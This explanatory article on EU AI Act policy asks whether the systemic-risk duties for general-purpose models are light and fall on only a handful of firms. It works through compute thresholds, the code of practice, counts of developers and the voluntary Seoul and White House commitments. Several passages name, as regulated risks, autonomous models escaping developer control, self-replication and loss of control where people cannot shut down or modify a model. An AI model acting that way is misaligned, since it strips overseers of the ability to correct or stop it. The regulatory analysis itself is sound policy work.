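# Are the EU's systemic-risk rules for AI light duties on a handful of firms?

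## The claim and the EU rules it describes

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Most of it regulates how people use AI, banning some practices and attaching conditions to uses it classes as high-risk. Chapter V places duties on the companies that make the large models on which many of those uses depend. The original proposal, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in 2021, had no such chapter. Legislators added it during the negotiations, after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had changed the public discussion.

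The strictest part of Chapter V applies only to the most capable models. Its supporters have often defended it as a small burden, arguing that it applies to a few developers, mostly American, and largely requires what they had already promised to do. People can accept or reject this argument about the size of the burden whatever they think of AI regulation in general. Much of the argument depends on a few legal terms.

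### Which models carry systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The models behind chatbots are the usual example. The legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, requires "significant generality" and excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. The company can be headquartered anywhere.

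The Act separates ordinary general-purpose models from exceptional ones mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and each round of adjustment takes a vast number of these calculations. The total does not depend on how fast the machines run.

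According to the European Commission's Q&A on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. A chip doing a million billion calculations per second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would take between eleven and twelve days. In late 2024 the Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros.

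Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as worded in July 2026, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can consider the number of users, among other factors.

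The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies reserve computing power long in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model falls short of the frontier despite the computation used to train it, and so poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, but if it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

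Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. The Commission's examples include models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that escape their developers' control. A chatbot that misquotes a shop's refund policy also does harm, but that harm is not specific to the most advanced models, because less advanced ones can cause it too.

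High-impact capabilities are defined as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do, so what counts as high-impact changes as the frontier advances, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In late July 2026 it was still at its original value, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, had not changed the article. As training runs grow, models behind the frontier can fall under the presumption, and the number of companies with extra duties can rise even if the number at the frontier does not.

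### The four duties

Providers of general-purpose models of every size have some obligations. They must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, four more duties come on top, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces them in full. (The institute is a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and runs an online edition of the law.)

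The provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous.

The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The duty covers risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use, so it begins before the model reaches customers. The Commission has said it expects discussions with providers to start early in development.

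Providers of models with systemic risk must keep records of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Under the Act, an incident is serious if the model directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

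The provider's remaining duty is cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure that houses it. This matters because a thief who copies a model's trained parameters effectively has the model.

Open-source release exempts providers of ordinary general-purpose models from some duties, but it brings no exemptions for models with systemic risk.

All four duties fit on less than a page, and their key words are open to interpretation. Article 55 does not specify how many tests a provider must run, who should run them, or what "adequate" cybersecurity means. One company might take it to mean good passwords and a locked server room, while another might take it to mean a programme to keep out foreign intelligence services. Judging whether the rules are light therefore requires looking at how they work in practice, which for most providers means looking at the code of practice.

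### The code of practice and its legal weight

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Two of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third, Safety and Security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting through three rounds of consultation. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the code "adequately covers" the obligations in the Act.

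Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while providers that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission states in its questions and answers that "The Code does not impose obligations", which is formally correct because the obligations come from the Act. Luca Bertuzzi, who reports on AI for the news service MLex, says in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025) that the code, though voluntary, "will set the regulatory benchmark" for companies. If the code merely explains existing law, its burden is the burden of the law, but if it works as the benchmark, its level of detail largely determines how heavy that burden is.

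Article 55(2) grants a presumption of conformity with the Act only to providers that comply with a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. The Commission had requested no such standard for general-purpose models when the code appeared. Until one exists, providers may use a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance", which is a weaker formula. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Commentators often mistakenly write that a company gains the presumption by following the code. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (Henry Papadatos, AI Frontiers, 2025) does so, and takes the phrase to mean that regulators will assume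 such a company is compliant.

Adherence to the code is easy to mistake for a presumption of conformity. Laura Caroli, a former adviser in the European Parliament, discussed the code's first draft in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, written in November 2024 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Caroli expected the code to have effects similar to a presumption of conformity, but added that the law does not allow anyone to call it that. A regulator who doubts a company must first find reasons to set a presumption aside, whereas a company offers its adherence to the code as evidence, and the regulator decides case by case how much weight to give it.

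Signing the code makes the Commission's questions fairly predictable, because the Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. But a company that carries out every measure in the safety chapter still cannot be certain that it complies with the law, so an estimate of the burden that counts only the code's measures may be somewhat low.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, including by fines, until 2 August 2026. The AI Office promised that, during that first year, it would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Nearly everything that supporters and critics said about the burden in 2024 and 2025 was therefore a forecast, made before the Commission could fine any provider.

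### Who has made the claim, and in what words

In the White House commitments, which began in July 2023, leading AI developers made voluntary promises to the US government on AI safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a further set of voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The idea that the EU's rules apply to very few companies predates the code. In its questions and answers of late 2024, the Commission wrote that models with systemic risk "are developed by a handful of companies", "although this may ...". In an article from the same period, Caroli wrote that "only a handful of models" met the threshold.

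The fullest version of the claim came on 10 July 2025, a few hours before the Commission published the code. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, a commentary for the website Tech Policy Press, argued against any delay. Risto Uuk leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which had taken part in the drafting. Caroli and Uuk wrote that "only a handful of companies" would have to contend with the strictest rules. Many of those companies already followed the Seoul commitments and had published safety frameworks before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. They said that even the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, had acknowledged that the code largely matched industry best practice. They concluded that the rules "reflect what many companies already do".

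Caroli and Uuk's wording is more careful than the slogan people may take from it. By writing "many", they allow that some covered companies may do none of this. They also treated the published frameworks as a sign of "progress toward" compliance, which implies that compliance was still incomplete. Their evidence comes from Seoul alone, whereas the broad form of the claim also counts the White House commitments among the promises that the EU wrote down.

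Ten days earlier, on 30 June 2025, the same website had published a different argument from the same premise. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) described the code as a compliance tool for "a small number of leading AI companies", by which they meant mainly American ones. Paul Nemitz is a retired Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. The small number made them suspicious. They argued that a few US firms had received privileged access to the text, and that the Commission should not prefer those firms' interests to the views of a thousand other participants. They did not argue that the rules would cost little. They expected companies to complain and then adapt, as Google had done with Europe's right to be forgotten and car makers had done with emission limits, and companies could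 do so even if the rules were quite expensive.

The experts who chaired the work on the safety chapter also endorsed the premise. In a July 2025 statement, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said that they had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers and urged the Commission to keep the scope narrow. On this view, the Commission has to keep the number of covered firms small, by changing the threshold or granting exceptions quickly, because the law does not guarantee it.

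The Commission still makes a cautious version of the claim. In its questions and answers on the code, last updated on 20 July 2026, it describes the safety chapter as relevant "only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models" and denies that the code adds burdens to those in the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it tells providers that signing "will reduce their administrative burden", compared with proving compliance another way. A company could save a good deal of paperwork by signing and still face far more than it did before the Act, so the promise is not evidence that the rules are light.

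Not all supporters of strong rules have made this argument. Members of the European Parliament who intervened in the summer of 2025 were more worried that the text had become too weak. Caroli and Uuk mention lawmakers who warned the Commission against diluting it further, and Jahangir refers to a group of members who objected to late cuts in public transparency and to softer provisions on risk. Papadatos welcomed the code because it would push developers beyond their current practice, and noted that no company's framework at the time fully covered every kind of risk the code requires signatories to consider. It is hard to claim without qualification both that the code records what companies already do and that its value lies in making them do more. A supporter can reconcile these claims by saying that the code matches the practice of the most careful developers and raises everyone else towards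 it, but then the burden differs greatly between companies.

In November 2024, Caroli wrote that responsible practices such as a risk management system were "not yet common practice" among providers. Eight months later, Caroli's joint commentary described many companies as already doing what the rules demanded. Both statements may be accurate, because several developers published their safety frameworks in between. But publishing a framework is weak evidence of a working risk management system, and doesn't show whether the company follows the framework.

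### Why cost became the argument to win

Supporters of the AI Act did not always emphasize how small its burden was. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that Brussels first presented the Act as the next GDPR, the EU privacy law that became a model for legislation elsewhere. After the 2024 European elections, politicians had come to believe that Europe was falling behind in technology and that its own laws might be part of the reason. The Commission was now under pressure to show that the Act did not harm innovation, and signatures from AI companies were the best proof it could get.

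Industry pressed the same point. On 30 June 2025, 33 European start-up founders and investors complained in a public letter that the code was still incomplete. On 3 July the chief executives of 46 large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. US technology companies and the Trump administration were also critical. The reply that the rules affect few companies and require little new of them answers a complaint about cost, whereas an appeal to the dangers of advanced AI, however sound, does not. That reply also implied that most of the European firms behind the letters had nothing to fear from the strictest provisions.

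### The four parts of the claim

The claim packs several assertions into one sentence, and they need different evidence.

Whether the rules reach only a few firms can be checked by counting them. The count depends on whether it includes every company with a model above 10^25 FLOP or only those at the frontier. It also changes over time, because training runs keep growing.

The claim that those firms are mostly American can also be checked by counting, but it matters more politically, because European politicians will care less about a cost that falls on large companies in California than about one that falls on European rivals trying to catch up. Yet Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, signed the letter of 3 July, so at least one European developer of general-purpose models thought the rules should be delayed.

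The third assertion is that the EU wrote existing promises into law. Comparing the texts is not enough to test this, because a company may break its promises or do things it never promised. A legal duty also differs in kind from a promise, even when the wording is the same, because a company can revise a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. The European think tank interface (2025) drew attention to this difference when it described the Act's requirements on documentation, evaluation and risk assessment as the first binding ones in the world.

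"Little burden" is the vaguest part of the claim and has at least two meanings. It can refer to everything a provider spends on meeting its duties, or only to the spending it would not have done otherwise. If a company already employs a large team to test its models for dangerous capabilities, the full cost is high but the additional cost might be small. Supporters who point to the Seoul commitments are arguing about the additional cost. Companies that complain about the rules tend to mean the full burden, including staff time and the risk of a later release.

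A rule that covers few firms isn't necessarily a light burden, though people tend to assume it is. The total burden of a rule is roughly the number of companies it covers multiplied by the average cost for each. A rule that costs ten companies €10 million apiece and a rule that costs ten thousand companies €10,000 apiece both cost €100 million. Someone worried about the European economy as a whole might reasonably call the first rule narrow, because it leaves nearly every business unaffected. But each company it covers pays a thousand times as much as each company covered by the second.

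A narrow scope may go together with heavier duties, since legislators can ask more of a few wealthy developers than they would of every software firm in Europe. The code fits this pattern, as ten of the twelve commitments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. The other two concern transparency and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk commit, among other things, to writing a Framework that sets out how they assess and limit systemic risk across their models. Before they release a model, they must send the AI Office a Model Report justifying why its risks are acceptable. They must also decide whether to go ahead with a model in light of what they find. In the recitals by Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise that the work merits "significant investment of time and resources".

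Other recitals limit the burden. The depth of assessment and reporting should be proportionate to the risk, providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and smaller companies should have simplified ways to comply. The overall burden will depend on the company. A developer that already tests its models for biological and cyber risks may have to add little beyond the reporting. One that has bought a great deal of computing power but never hired a safety team would have to build most of the system from scratch. The compute threshold applies to both in the same way.

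## How many companies are covered, and where they are based

Supporters who say that the strictest rules apply to a handful of firms may be counting different things. By mid-2025, twelve developers had trained an estimated 33 models above the compute threshold. The code had 29 signatories in February 2026. The claim is about how many companies offer a model above the threshold in the EU, which outsiders can only estimate.

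### Estimating training compute

Developers rarely publish how much computation went into a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July 2025 to help companies work out whether the rules apply to them. They are not binding, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. For many large language models, the European Commission (2025) accepts a simple approximation:

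C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

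Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is therefore almost four times over the threshold. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a model that uses only some of them for each token, the full parameter count would give too high a figure.

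A provider can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they reach. The ten thousand chips that would reach the threshold in under twelve days at full speed need about 29 days if they average 40% of their peak.

The Commission asks only that an estimate of training computation be accurate to within 30%. It also decides which computation counts toward the total. If a company generates its own training text with an AI model and keeps it private, the computation used to generate it counts, including for text the company discarded. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, a technique called distillation. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

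### Models above the threshold

The best public count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP comes from Epoch AI and runs to mid-2025. Epoch checked the releases of companies known to have enough hardware to train such models, then searched leaderboards and popular downloads for models from lesser-known developers. It found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that were probably below it but that it could not rule out. It did not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately.

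Epoch rates nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. Where a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch often infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would have put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance, when the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

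These errors matter most for developers near the threshold. Inflection, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco are on the list only because of models that Epoch puts at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Slightly lower estimates would remove all three and leave nine developers.

The list is also more than a year old, and the real count must now be well above 33. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases fiftyfold in just under two and a half years, so the threshold is roughly the amount used to train frontier models when OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023.

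### Providers, by country

The rules cover the developer of a model above the threshold only if the model reaches the EU market. It can do so through a download, a chatbot, a phone app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. Covered developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A developer can stay outside the rules by clearly excluding use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the provider.

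The table groups the developers on Epoch's list by home country. The last column is a judgement about whether the systemic-risk rules apply to them. The duties mostly apply to newer models for now, because older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

| Country | Developers (models above 10^25 FLOP) | Total models | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Meta (2), xAI (2), Inflection (2), NVIDIA (1) | 26 | Almost certainly for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta; probably for xAI and NVIDIA; doubtful for Inflection, whose models are right at the threshold |
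| China | Zhipu AI (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 | Only if they offer these models in the EU; Huawei's is barely above the threshold |
| France | Mistral AI (2) | 2 | Almost certainly |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 | Only if it offers the model in the EU; barely above the threshold |

People close to the rules also tend to name the strongest entries. The experts who drafted the safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the developers whose models the new rules would cover.

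"Mostly American" describes the models better than their developers. US companies made 26 of the 33 models, or 79%, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone made 19. Seven of the twelve developers are American, or six of nine without the three borderline companies.

The American share is probably even higher among companies that sell in Europe, since the developers whose presence there is in doubt are mainly Chinese and Saudi. Mistral is the only developer on the list from the EU. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, appears among the 33. But several Chinese models might be above the threshold, including the video generator Kling, which Epoch could not rule out.

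The Commission is much better placed to count, because providers must notify it of their models. *Article 52.6*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. There is no sign that it had done so by December 2026. Its July 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, covers new complaint channels and a new scientific adviser but mentions no list. Protecting trade secrets hardly seems to justify withholding the names of models that anyone can use.

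The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office must therefore have a working idea of which companies belong in that group.

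TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on a Spanish technology site, reported that more than thirty companies had received requests from Brussels. But some of the requests dealt with copyright and transparency, which also concern ordinary models, so the figure is not a count of systemic-risk providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies had received requests.

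### Signatories are a different group

The newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. This doesn't measure how many companies are under the strictest rules, because any provider of a general-purpose model can sign, and one without a systemic-risk model can take on the safety commitments voluntarily. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land, but is almost certainly covered by the strictest rules anyway.

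Epoch's list includes only eleven other developers, so at least 18 of the 29 signatories have no model on it. The systemic-risk rules therefore probably don't apply to most signatories.

Five of the six signatories named above are American, but that doesn't show that most of the 29 are. If every US developer on Epoch's list except Meta had signed, they and Amazon and Microsoft would make eight American companies. A majority would require at least seven more American signatories, none of them with a model on the list.

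### The drafters' number and their warning

The drafters of the safety chapter said in a July 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that they had repeatedly told the AI Office, and had said in public, that they were assuming only about 5 to 15 providers. Epoch's list at that time had nine to twelve developers, which is within that range.

The drafters based the number on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which they read as covering only risks specific to the frontier, where only a few companies can be at any one time. The 10^25 threshold was supposed to identify those companies, and the drafters thought it may have been appropriate when legislators adopted the Act and only a handful of models exceeded it. (In 2023 The Future Society counted two providers.) But the drafters warned that it might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and cited estimates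 that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

They proposed four remedies that they said the Commission already had the power to use. It could raise the threshold and set up a "rapid and reliable" way for providers to contest the presumption that their model carries systemic risk. It could also explore criteria other than compute, such as what a model can do, and issue enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

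### Forecasts of how many models will pass

The drafters' figure of "hundreds" is in line with the published forecasts. One group of researchers used Epoch's data to estimate the distribution of training compute across future releases, then counted the models above each threshold. Their 90% range for the end of 2028 was 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) considers a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP, and still projects that many models will exceed it. Epoch's researchers projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment in hardware, the price of computing power and the length of training. They then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, with a few close to it and many far below. They drew a growing number of models from that distribution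 each year and counted how many exceeded the threshold.

Their median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In the conservative scenario, where investment in the largest computing cluster stalls at $30 billion, the 2030 figure is 61. In the aggressive scenario, where a single cluster costs $1 trillion, it is 528. The researchers lowered their investment assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios because the first versions implied an unreasonable demand for electricity.

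The forecast covers only "notable" models, meaning those that are widely used or cited, expensive, state of the art or historically important. It also leaves out versions made by training an existing model further, so the true totals could be higher.

The number of companies covered will probably grow more slowly than the number of models. The developers on Epoch's mid-2025 list had just under three models each. If that average held, 103 to 306 models would come from about 37 to 111 developers. The average will probably rise, because OpenAI and Google keep releasing new models while their old ones stay in the count, and because some developers will stop competing. Even if it doubled, the lower forecast of 103 models would still imply 18 or 19 developers, more than the drafters had planned for.

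The group that forecast to 2028 also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast under that threshold was 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Since leading developers often release several models a year, that could easily mean fewer than ten companies. The drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 companies is therefore reasonable if the law follows the frontier, as its definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, but much too low for the later 2020s if the law keeps a fixed threshold from 2024.

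### What the Commission has done about it

The Commission has partly adopted one of the four remedies. Judging by its public announcements, the systemic-risk threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission says it can change this without going back to legislators. It did raise the lower threshold, which identifies general-purpose models of any kind. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's analysis, notes that this rose tenfold, from 10^22 FLOP in the draft guidelines to 10^23 in the final ones. But the lower threshold is only in the guidelines, whereas the systemic-risk threshold is in the Act itself and takes a formal legal measure to change.

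Raising the systemic-risk threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would have removed Mistral, Aramco and all three Chinese developers from the table above, leaving only American companies. Only two of the 33 models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above that level. Eight more, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate and might be above it. According to Epoch's forecast, however, more than 200 models would exceed even the higher threshold by 2030, so the Commission would have to keep raising it.

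The Commission has partly adopted one remedy, a procedure for contesting the presumption, which its guidelines set out eight days after the drafters' statement. A provider should support its arguments with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises it to also describe the model's design and training. The Commission then considers how the model performs and how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A provider cannot escape the systemic-risk class by arguing that its safeguards make a dangerous model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of complying with the duties.

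If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. This process may be reliable, but the guidelines set no deadline for a decision, so it doesn't guarantee the speed the drafters wanted. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. A company with a model of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have a strong case today, since the largest known training run used more than thirty times as much, but it would still have to start assessing and reporting risks while it waited. If it won, it would have to notify the Commission again when the relevant facts changed substantially, and the Commission could then reverse its decision.

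The Commission is still researching capability criteria and has not yet replaced the compute test. In October 2025 it presented six outside studies on classifying models (European Commission, 2025). One proposed a way to identify high-impact capabilities, another examined compute thresholds, and a third considered a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk.

There is less evidence on enforcement priorities. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* describes a focus on procedural rules for general-purpose models in 2026. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that enforcement priorities were on the agenda when the European AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, met on 17 September. Neither amounts to a public statement that only frontier-specific risks count, and the Commission does not appear to have made one.

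The Commission can also widen the group by designating models below the threshold, and it has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Designation is the obvious way to deal with a small but very capable distilled model. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, must give new reasons, and must wait another six months if the Commission upholds the designation. A provider that crossed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission is worse off, because its duties date from the crossing and the Commission can fine it for not notifying.

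### When changing someone else's model makes a company a provider

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained. If each of them became a provider, the rules would cover far more than a few firms. The Commission avoids this by using a rule of thumb that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

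Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the one-third limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. By the formula above, a company would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens to reach that limit. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, the length of several thousand long books, takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly one five-thousandth of the limit.

Developers of closed models often keep their training compute secret. If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company modifying a model equivalent to Llama, but with unknown training compute, would therefore reach the limit with about a quarter of the compute needed for Llama itself.

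A company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute takes on the full set of extra duties for the modified version, starting with notification. The same can happen to a company that starts from a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for presumed systemic risk. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The second company becomes a provider because it added more than a third of the original compute. Its model is presumed to have systemic risk, although the original developer's was not, because the original training counts towards the total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

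When the Commission wrote its rule on modified models, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification would turn a company into a provider of a systemic-risk model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission expects more companies to qualify as they use more compute to modify models, and has said it may change its approach if they do. For now, a European start-up that builds a product on OpenAI's or Mistral's model, or fine-tunes it on its own data, is very unlikely to have any of the duties for systemic risk.

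## The code's duties compared with the Seoul and White House promises

The rules add less work for a developer that had already promised to do the same things, and supporters say most of the covered firms had. The promises are in two short texts, the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The duties are in the code's safety chapter.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

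Seven US companies were the first to make the White House commitments. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight promises. One is that company staff and outside experts would "red-team" the model for every major release, which means attacking it on purpose to find out what harm it could do. They would test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as discrimination.

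The companies also promised to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect the trained parameters of unreleased models from hackers and insiders, and to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. They agreed to develop watermarks or similar ways to show that AI had generated audio or an image. They also agreed to publish a report on every significant new model, prioritize research on societal risks, and develop AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

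Promises that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else on the market at the time. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they expected some law to follow, although the text does not specify which government's. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that some promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

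The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 had a wider membership. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists all seven White House companies and nine others: IBM and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.)

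The Seoul text opens by repeating all eight White House subjects, in shortened form, as "current best practices". Its main addition is the safety framework, which each company promised to publish before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if it could not. The companies also promised to assign responsibility and resources for this work, be open about how they were carrying it out, and explain what part governments, academics and the public played in it.

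The Seoul commitments apply to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, which is also how the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities. Eight of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were among the 16 original signatories, and they had trained 29 of the 33 models above the compute threshold. The other four were NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco. Supporters are therefore largely right about who had made promises, though this doesn't show how closely the promises resemble the code.

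### The Framework and the risks it must cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's ten commitments and their appendices. A duty in the code matches the Seoul and White House promises if a company that had fully kept them would have little to add. It is stricter if companies had promised something on the same subject but the code specifies more of what they must do. It is new if neither voluntary text contains it.

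Commitment 1, the Framework, is the one most obviously based on the Seoul promises. A signatory sets out its risk tiers and the safeguards it would need at each, in the kind of document the Seoul companies had promised. The code also requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The signatory must review the Framework regularly and record any departure from its own rules, with the reasons. The duty to record departures is stricter than the Seoul promises, because the Seoul companies promised to keep reviewing their governance but did not promise to record their own breaches.

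Under the Seoul text, each company decides for itself which risks are severe. The code fixes four that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier for malicious people to cause such an attack, or makes the attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
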